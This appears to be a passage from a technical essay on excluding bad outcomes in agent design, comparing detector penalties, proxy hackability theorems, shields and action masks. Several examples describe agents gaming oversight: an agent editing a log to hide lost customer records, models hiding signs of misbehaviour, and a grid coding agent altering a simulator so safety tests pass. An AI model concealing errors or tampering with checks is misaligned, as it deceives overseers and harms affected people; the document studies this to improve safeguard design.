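A large enough C therefore makes up for a poor detector if d is greater than f. If d equals f, the penalty has no effect, and if d is less than f, it makes Y' more attractive.

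In 1968, the economist Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to crime. A $10,000 fine that an offender pays one time in a hundred costs him as much on average as a $100 fine he pays every time. Raising a fine costs the state very little, while catching more offenders takes more police, so heavy fines with rare detection can be a cheaper way to deter crime.

Raising the penalty stops working once the agent can't pay it. Under limited liability, the agent can lose at most its budget plus the value of continuing when an alarm is raised, so the effective penalty is at most (d − f) times that amount. The principal then has to pay a bonus whenever the detector doesn't raise an alarm.

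False alarms are another reason not to raise C too far. An agent that always avoids Y' still loses Cf on average. At the threshold, this loss is Tf/(d − f). The table gives the figures for the AI assistant when its only options are to ask for detail or give an extreme answer, which makes T equal to 70.

| Detection rate d | False-alarm rate f | C must exceed | Average cost of false alarms per conversation |
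|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 143 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 175 | 17.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 3,500 | 350 |

Asking earns a reward of only 1, so if the assistant could decline a conversation for a reward of zero, it would decline every conversation in the last three rows. The principal can prevent this by adding Cf to the reward for each conversation, which cancels the average penalty from false alarms.

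Adding a constant doesn't help if some harmless actions set off more false alarms than others. Suppose that all three answers are available and that "very dissatisfied" originally has a reward of only −20, so the extreme answer is worth 8.5 and the moderate one 7. The detector catches 90% of very dissatisfied people, but it also fires for 20% of people who are merely dissatisfied. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 0.9C = 0.045C for the extreme answer and 0.1 × 0.2C = 0.02C for the moderate one. The assistant gives moderate answers when C is between 60 and 300. Above 300, it only asks for detail, so the penalty still excludes Y', but the principal gets an assistant worth 1 instead of 7. With a perfect detector, an oversized penalty wouldn't reduce an optimal agent's reward.

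### When the agent can avoid the detector

The detection rate may also depend on how the agent produces Y'. Suppose an agent tidies a company's files, and Y' is the loss of a customer's records. The agent earns 5 for careful work, which never loses the records, and 10 for careless work, which always loses them. A nightly check of the log detects 90% of these losses, with no false alarms. But the agent can also work carelessly and then edit the log so that the check never detects the loss. Editing the log takes some effort, so this earns 8.

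| C | Careful | Careless | Careless, with edited log | Agent's choice | Losses the check detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 8 | Careless | 90% |
| 2 | 5 | 8.2 | 8 | Careless | 90% |
| 3 | 5 | 7.3 | 8 | Careless, with edited log | 0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | −890 | 8 | Careless, with edited log | 0% |

The agent loses the records whatever the penalty C is, and raising C above about 2.2 only changes how it loses them. If the agent couldn't edit the log, any C above 5.6 would have ruled out Y'. The principal can't use the nightly check to tell these two cases apart, because recorded losses fall to zero in both.

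For the general condition, let h(a) be the probability that the detector fires when the agent takes action a, including false alarms. The action is then worth r(a) − C·h(a). Let a₀ be the avoiding action that is worth most once the penalty is included. The penalty excludes Y' exactly when every action a that can produce Y' satisfies

C[h(a) − h(a₀)] > r(a) − r(a₀).

In words, each way of producing Y' must add more expected penalty than reward. If the check detected even 1% of losses after the agent edited the log, a C above 300 would be enough. But if it also raised a false alarm for 2% of careful work, careful work would incur the penalty more often than careless work with an edited log, and raising C would strengthen the agent's incentive to work carelessly and edit the log.

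The principal can also make concealment harder. Suppose a better-protected log took so much effort to edit that careless work with an edited log earned only 4. The agent would then prefer careful work to that option at any C, and the original threshold of 5.6 would apply again.

Bonuses do no better than penalties here. An avoiding action always passes Hermalin and Katz's test against risky actions when the principal can see outcomes, but it can fail when the principal sees only the detector. Careful work and careless work with an edited log both always keep the detector silent, so the principal can't tell them apart. Any payment for silence goes to both, and the careless version is still worth 3 more to the agent. A single avoiding action is therefore enough to exclude the outcome only if the principal can observe the difference it makes.

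There is some evidence that trained agents exploit measurements. Researchers have found that models penalised for visible signs of misbehaviour can learn to hide the signs and continue misbehaving. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier case without any penalty, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned model that supplied its reward mistakenly rewarded this. A principal can test a detector against every method of concealment it has thought of, but a more capable agent may find others.

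### Unhackable proxies

A penalty that depends on a detector is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that the principal cares about. Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. If no such switch exists, the two rewards are unhackable, even if some switches change one expected reward and leave the other the same.

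For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic one time in five. The owner gets 1.2 clean rooms on average, and the proxy reward is 0.2. If the robot cleaned only the attic, the owner would get 1 clean room, but the proxy reward would be higher, at 1.

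The main theorem is that this nearly always happens when the agent can choose any stochastic policy (one that may randomise). Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The argument is simplest when the agent can toss a coin at the start of a run to decide which policy to follow.

1. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and that neither is trivial. Take a best policy for the true reward and a best policy for the proxy. At least one of them must be best for both, because otherwise each reward would strictly prefer its own and the pair would be hackable. In the same way, some policy is worst for both.
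2. Mix these two by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the expected value under each reward rises in a straight line from its minimum to its maximum.
3. Any other policy has the same true value as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy value as the mixture at some λ = β. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.5. The mixture at 0.4 then has a higher true value than the policy but a lower proxy value, so the rewards are hackable after all. Therefore α and β must be equal.
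4. One number now determines each policy's position under both rewards, so they rank all policies identically.

This argument doesn't cover agents whose choices can depend only on the current state. In a hallway, for example, an agent without memory can toss a coin at every step, but it can't toss a coin once and then keep walking in the direction it chose. Skalse and colleagues prove the result for these agents too. Their proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means the agent can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction.

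Many restrictions on the policies therefore don't help. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within some small margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take one particular action in each state. It also holds for the set of policies that give every action a positive probability, as softmax policies do.

For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the policies that never randomise, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They gradually change the true reward and stop when some policies tie, just before the order of two policies would reverse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted: the vectors that record how often each policy takes each action in each state must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for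 instance, any two non-trivial rewards rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

A set that small can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a set containing only the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. This rules out a reversal between those two policies, but not between other policies the agent might pass through during training.

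### What the theorem implies for a penalty

If d and f are the same whatever the agent does, the penalty is a good proxy. In a single choice, it differs from an ordinary penalty of C(d − f) only by the constant Cf, so both penalties rank all policies in the same order. If the agent can affect d, as it can by editing the log, the ranking generally changes. When it does, the theorem guarantees that the proxy ranks some worse policy above a better one.

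However, a hackable penalty can still exclude Y', because exclusion depends only on which policies rank highest, while the theorem covers every pair of policies. For example, if the AI assistant's original rewards are the true ones, replacing them with 0 for "very dissatisfied" and 1 for everything else excludes Y', as before. But this proxy is hackable, because it ranks asking above the extreme answer and the true rewards rank asking below it.

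An unhackable proxy also doesn't guarantee that Y' never occurs. Suppose the proxy gives 0 for "neutral" and 1 for everything else. Asking is then worth 0 and both answers are worth 1. If the assistant can't randomise, this proxy never reverses the true order, but the extreme answer is among the choices that are optimal under the proxy, so Y' can occur.

The theorem matters more for a policy that training has not made optimal. It applies even to policies close to the best, so a small improvement in proxy reward late in training can still make the policy worse. How often this happens is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and that their definition is strict enough to count harmless reversals, such as a dishwashing robot's failure to discover a policy that would solve climate change. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues,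 who found hacking in five of nine settings.

An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment penalises itself only for the outcomes the model predicts, so a related problem remains even when the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on the same large policy sets, any two non-trivial models that rank policies differently must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

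It also limits how serious these reversals can be. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, if one policy scores higher in the model and another scores higher in the true environment, the two margins can't both exceed about δ/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. The bound grows in proportion to the range of rewards, so a penalty of 1,000 makes it about a thousand times as large. A principal therefore can't use a bigger penalty to make up for a model that misses the outcome.

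### Bad outcomes nobody listed

A principal who has designated Y' at least knows what to look for. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study bad outcomes that the designer hasn't listed. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could penalise both actions after discovering them. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any failure it has identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

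They define catastrophe using two reference values.

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and do little harm.
- The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward function chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something useless to people.

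Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent with the random goal produces. (In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in a related paper, measure how far performance has fallen from the value without any agent towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.)

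In the model, the designer fixes a reward for each outcome before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly what every policy would lead to and chooses the best one for that reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about. Under these conditions, Theorem 1 states that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to contain at least

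KL(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2) / p

bits of information about the true reward. The numerator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with these probabilities. The denominator, p, is the attainability, the highest probability with which a capable agent could expect to bring about any one specified outcome.

Suppose the agent goes down the proxy's list of outcomes, from best to worst, until it reaches one it can bring about. It will consider about 1/p outcomes on average. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to be right about a very large number of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

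The formula's result varies widely with its inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p at one in a million, the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is roughly the plain text of a short novel and hardly prohibitive. For the requirement to reach a terabyte for each outcome, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities for a real agent, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the problem.

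A more basic objection is to the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learns it is bad to black out one city learns nothing about blacking out another. People's preferences are far more structured, and one short rule can cover an enormous number of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where outcomes in the same group share a reward and rewards are independent between groups. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this could still be tiny, but their calculation assumes that the agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them. A broad group such as "the lights stay on" almost certainly contains an outcome the agent can achieve. If p is one half and the other inputs are unchanged, the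 requirement is fewer than five bits.

The objection only partly removes the concern, because "the lights stay on" also includes outcomes that are terrible in other ways. The designer would have to divide this group of outcomes into smaller ones, which are harder to attain. The amount of information a safe reward needs therefore depends on how well an agent can generalise from a few judgements about outcomes to the rest, which the theorem doesn't settle.

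This is consistent with the results about exclusion, because a penalty on Y' only has to distinguish Y' from everything else. But once the penalty has excluded Y', the agent chooses the best remaining policy according to its reward, and the penalty doesn't prevent that policy from producing another outcome just as bad.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Marklund and colleagues propose limiting how strongly the agent optimises. P₀ chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, which are harmless but not very useful. The limited agent maximises the usual objective for language models, with P₀ in place of the starting model and λ in place of 1/β, so a small λ keeps it close to P₀. By Theorem 3, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some λ above zero give an expected true reward higher than V₀. This requires only that some of the policies in P₀ may turn out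 to be better than others, since optimising the proxy slightly can then favour the better ones. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or λ, and the improvement could be very small.

The proofs also assume that the designer never revises the reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They leave the question of when this would prevent catastrophe to future work.

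Limiting the agent offers some protection against outcomes nobody thought to penalise, but it can stop the principal from excluding Y' as well. If some policy in P₀ can produce Y', the limited agent still chooses that policy with positive probability, however large the penalty.

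## Removing the action instead of pricing it

A principal who controls which actions are available can forbid the dangerous one instead of penalising its outcome. Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that blocking an action can work better than discouraging it with a large negative reward, because larger later rewards could outweigh the penalty. They added that errors in the agent's model of the world could make this problem worse.

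The threshold results show that a penalty above the threshold already accounts for anything the agent could gain later, provided the problem is finite, the agent is optimal and bears its losses in full, and the principal knows the range of possible rewards. The argument for removing the action is strongest when the principal is wrong about the rewards. Suppose the principal expects rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and a violation ten steps after the wrong action. It sets a penalty of 1 per step, about nine times the threshold of 0.11. If a bug then lets the agent collect 1,000 per step during those ten steps, the threshold rises to about 106 and the penalty no longer deters the agent, whereas blocking the action would still prevent it.

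Removing the action also makes the agent's beliefs matter less. An agent that underestimates the probability of Y' by a factor of a hundred gives the penalty a hundredth of its proper weight, but it still can't take an action that isn't available. Limited liability stops mattering too, because if the principal removes the extreme answer, the AI assistant's best option in the last round is the moderate one, whatever its budget.

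To block an action, the principal has to recognise it before it takes effect. The principal in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model can't reward actions individually, so could hardly block them individually either. Leike and colleagues see the main drawback of blocking as the burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. They suggest training a model to estimate this, with help from other AI agents if necessary.

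### Computing which actions to allow

If the principal can describe what each action might lead to, a program can work out which actions to forbid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the result a shield. The paper treats the problem as a game against the environment, which may respond to each action in any way that the principal's description permits. The standard solution has four steps.

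1. Start with every state in which Y' has not occurred.
2. Delete each state in which every action might lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to stay inside the set.

For example, suppose a delivery robot works near a staircase, and Y' is a fall.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
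| Depot | Wait | Depot |
| Depot | Leave | Hall |
| Hall | Go back | Depot |
| Hall | Long way | Lab |
| Hall | Short cut | Lab, landing |
| Lab | Return | Hall |
| Landing | Turn | Hall, top of stairs |
| Landing | Continue | Top of stairs |
| Top of stairs | Brake | Hall, fallen |
| Top of stairs | Continue | Fallen |

The first pass deletes the top of the stairs, where both actions might cause a fall. The second deletes the landing, because both of its actions might lead to the top of the stairs. The third deletes nothing, since the robot can leave the hall by going back or taking the long way. The depot, the hall and the lab remain, and the only action the shield blocks in them is the short cut.

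Each remaining state has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action leads outside the set. A robot that starts in the set therefore never falls and never runs out of moves. The shield also blocks no more than it must, because in any state that the algorithm deletes, such as the landing, the robot has some chance of falling whatever it does.

The starting state therefore survives exactly when some policy avoids Y' completely. In a finite problem with full liability, a large enough penalty works under the same condition. An optimal agent then does equally well under either method, because in both cases it follows the best policy that never produces Y'.

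Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add 6 litres. The game used to compute the shield had 602 states, and the program finished in less than a second.

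A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent chooses it. If the shield replaces forbidden actions, the agent may never learn to avoid them. Even if the program also penalises each forbidden choice, Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the trained agent may still make some, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

In their experiments on a nine-by-nine grid with walls and bombs, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions didn't reach the maximum reward, while a shielded agent reached it without breaking the rules. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed.

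### What can happen and how often

The algorithm used no probabilities, so a principal who knows what can happen, but not how often, can still compute a shield. That principal can't compute a sufficient penalty, because it depends on the probabilities. Suppose the robot slips onto the landing in one short cut out of ten, and that turning and braking each fail one time in ten. A robot that always tries to turn and brake then falls once in 1,000 short cuts. If the short cut earns an average of 1 more than the long way, and the robot carries on after a fall, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. If each probability were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to exceed a million, but the shield would be the same.

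However, a shield that ignores probabilities treats a risk of one in a billion like a risk of one in two. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classical shield blocks every action that could later lead to a bad state, however improbably, and so may block most actions. A realistic model of a car in traffic would rule out few transitions entirely. If every action carries some risk, the algorithm deletes every state, and neither a shield nor a penalty can exclude Y'.

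The principal might settle for keeping the probability of Y' within some limit, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without also blocking some policies that stay within it. In a version of their example, the limit is 50%, and chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that always produces Y'. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room is within the limit, whichever room it is. To permit both such policies, the shield has to allow the dangerous action in both rooms, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to produce Y'. The shield can't rule out that agent because it observes only the room the agent enters, not what the agent would have done in the other.

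Heck and colleagues offer some compromises. One shield assumes the worst about the paths it doesn't observe, and in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Another assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They also construct shields that always stay within the limit and allow more actions as they process more records of agents' behavior, though these shields can need a very large number of records before they become permissive.

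### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Action masking is a simple way to prevent a neural network policy from choosing forbidden actions. For a softmax policy, the program replaces the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before computing the probabilities. For example, four actions with equal scores each have a probability of 25%. If the program masks one, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the computer rounds the masked action's probability to zero.

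Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 for each resource a worker harvested and 1 for each it brought back to base. Many commands were invalid, such as an order to a square with no unit on it. The researchers either penalised invalid commands by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1, or masked many of them. The table shows the average reward per episode at the end of training, over four runs.

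| Map | No penalty | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

The agent could usually command only two units, so a randomly chosen square contained one 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. With penalties, agents on the larger maps almost always stopped choosing invalid units, but they also gathered almost nothing, much like the theorem-proving model in Li and Shi's inaction trap.

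The masked agents hadn't learned the rules, though. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average reward on the two largest maps fell to about 17, and the agents chose an invalid unit 150 times or more in episodes of at most 200 steps.

Invalid commands do nothing in this game, so the experiment measures how efficiently agents learn and provides little evidence about preventing harm. The mask was also incomplete, because it covered the choice of unit and target but not every detail of a command.

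Later work supports this. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a task in which the agent could use an "off" action only a limited number of times, and a mask reserved it for periods of high predicted consumption. Without the mask, the agent didn't learn an effective policy at any noise level.

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes a method between removing an action and penalising it. The method adds the total probability of the invalid actions, multiplied by a constant, to the quantity that training minimises. Unlike a penalty in the reward, this takes effect even if the agent never tries an invalid action. It still leaves those actions with a probability near zero, not exactly zero.

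### Six bearings and one repair crew

The most informative recent comparison is a machine maintenance simulation in *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026). Six bearings wear out at different rates, and a crew can service one at a time. Each working bearing costs 1 per step to run, a service costs 25, and a failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the experiment.

The experiments compared two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with a planner that treats any failure as infinitely costly and a fixed rule that services worn bearings. The learning agents were also trained with ten times the failure penalty, or with a mask that forbade doing nothing whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left. In the results below, a serviced bearing always repeats its original life.

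| Method | Failures, penalty 1,000 | Failures, penalty 10,000 | Total cost, penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 49,176 |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | 231,336 |
| DQN | 6.0 | 5.7 | 66,856 |
| DQN, tenfold penalty | 6.0 | 4.7 | 65,744 |
| DQN, mask | 5.0 | 4.3 | 83,458 |
| PPO | 5.1 | 1.2 | 54,780 |
| PPO, tenfold penalty | 3.9 | 1.5 | 55,429 |
| PPO, mask | 2.3 | 1.1 | 73,921 |

Many of these penalties were too small to make failures the more expensive option overall. A failed bearing no longer costs anything to run, so at a penalty of 5,000, letting all six fail costs 37,534 over the whole episode, less than the planner's schedule. At a penalty of 10,000, it costs 67,534, more than the planner's schedule.

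DQN's neglect of maintenance is more likely to come from a failure to learn than from discounting, the cause Lee and colleagues suggest. At γ = 0.99 its effective horizon is about 100 steps, while even the shortest-lived bearing lasts 515. But an optimal agent with the same γ that knows how much life is left could delay the service until the last step before a failure. The service would then reduce its return by 25, and continued running by about 100 after discounting, but it would avoid a penalty of 10,000 one step away. Raising γ to 0.999 also made little difference. Lee and colleagues also mention exploration and approximation errors as possible factors.

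The mask didn't prevent failures. It forced the agent to service a bearing but didn't specify which one, so the agent could service a healthy bearing while a worn one failed. A shield computed by the deletion algorithm would have required that, for every number k, no more than k bearings be within k steps of failure. For example, if two bearings each have one step left, the crew can save only one. Under this rule, the agent could postpone maintenance until it was nearly due and still never have a failure, provided the estimates of remaining life were exact.

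Each setting had only three training runs, and some of the differences for PPO are within the variation between runs. The planner's zero follows from the constraint the researchers imposed on it, as they acknowledge. The planner's main practical disadvantage was that it took about 90 minutes per episode, compared with about ten seconds for the trained agents.

Direct comparisons between removing an action and penalizing it seem to be rare for language-model agents. *VAM* (2026) trains language models on chess with an explicit set of allowed moves, but a move outside the set only incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. This becomes a true mask only as the penalty goes to infinity. Korbak and colleagues' idea of discarding any text that contains a curse word is closer to a hard restriction, because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

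### When the model is wrong or too cautious

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the shield's model permits. If the long way in the robot example can also lead to the landing when the floor is wet, and the principal doesn't know this, the shield will allow the robot to take the long way. The robot may then end up on the landing, where no action is certain to be safe. A program needs a fallback for such states. The obvious one is the least risky action, but the principal can identify it only by knowing the probabilities.

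The principal can avoid this mistake by marking more transitions as possible, but the robot then loses useful options. Suppose people in the hall might push the robot onto the landing at any moment. Every action in the hall is then unsafe, so the algorithm deletes the hall, and then the lab, because the lab's only exit is through the hall. The robot may only wait in the depot. Outcomes that depend on other agents often have this effect, because the shield must allow for anything the others might do. Alshiekh and colleagues included a moving opponent in one of their grids, but they gave the shield a precise model of how the opponent moves.

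Removing extreme answers from the AI assistant's options requires a filter that recognises them, so the uncertainty moves from detecting the outcome to recognising the action. If the filter recognises only 98% of extreme answers, an assistant that tries to give one still produces Y' with probability 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand.

The agent could instead learn by trial which actions are forbidden. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study this for problems where working out the mask in advance is impractical, for example because it would mean checking every possible design of a building. They criticise the usual practice of penalising invalid actions because it treats invalidity like a noisy reward. One violation is enough to establish that an action is invalid, so the agent has no reason to try that action again.

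In their model, d unknown numbers determine the mask, each attempt reveals an exact score, and an episode lasts H steps unless an invalid action ends it early. Rewards are at most 1 per step. Over T episodes, any algorithm loses at least (H/4) × min(T, d − 1) in the worst case, and theirs loses at most H × min(T, d). With d = 50, H = 100 and at least 50 episodes, its worst-case loss is between 1,225 and 5,000. A better plan can reduce the loss by testing doubtful actions near the end of an episode, when little reward remains. This helps if a mistake only loses reward, but if the mistake is Y' itself, the agent has to make it somewhere harmless, such as a simulation.

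### When nobody has a model

A penalty requires much less knowledge to apply, because the program only has to recognise Y' when it occurs, without knowing which actions led there. Omi and colleagues make this argument for systems that are hard to model, such as an agent that plays a game from images. Designers of complex systems typically use simplified models, and a guarantee from such a model may not hold for the real system. An agent that learns its own model has a related problem early in training, when it has little data to correct its mistakes.

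The safeguards use penalties and need only labels for dangerous things, such as lava. The agent starts with simple tasks and carries what it has learned into riskier ones, which is meant to limit accidents during learning. The paper reports "near-minimal safety violations" in tests on a grid, a first-person video game and the fine-tuning of a language model.

A near-minimal chance of the outcome is a weaker result than zero, and a principal who starts without a model has few ways to improve on it. The principal can raise the penalty as accidents occur, as Nangue Tasse and colleagues do, but the agent has to cause some accidents first. A shield requires information about which transitions are impossible, and records of those accidents can only show that certain transitions are possible.
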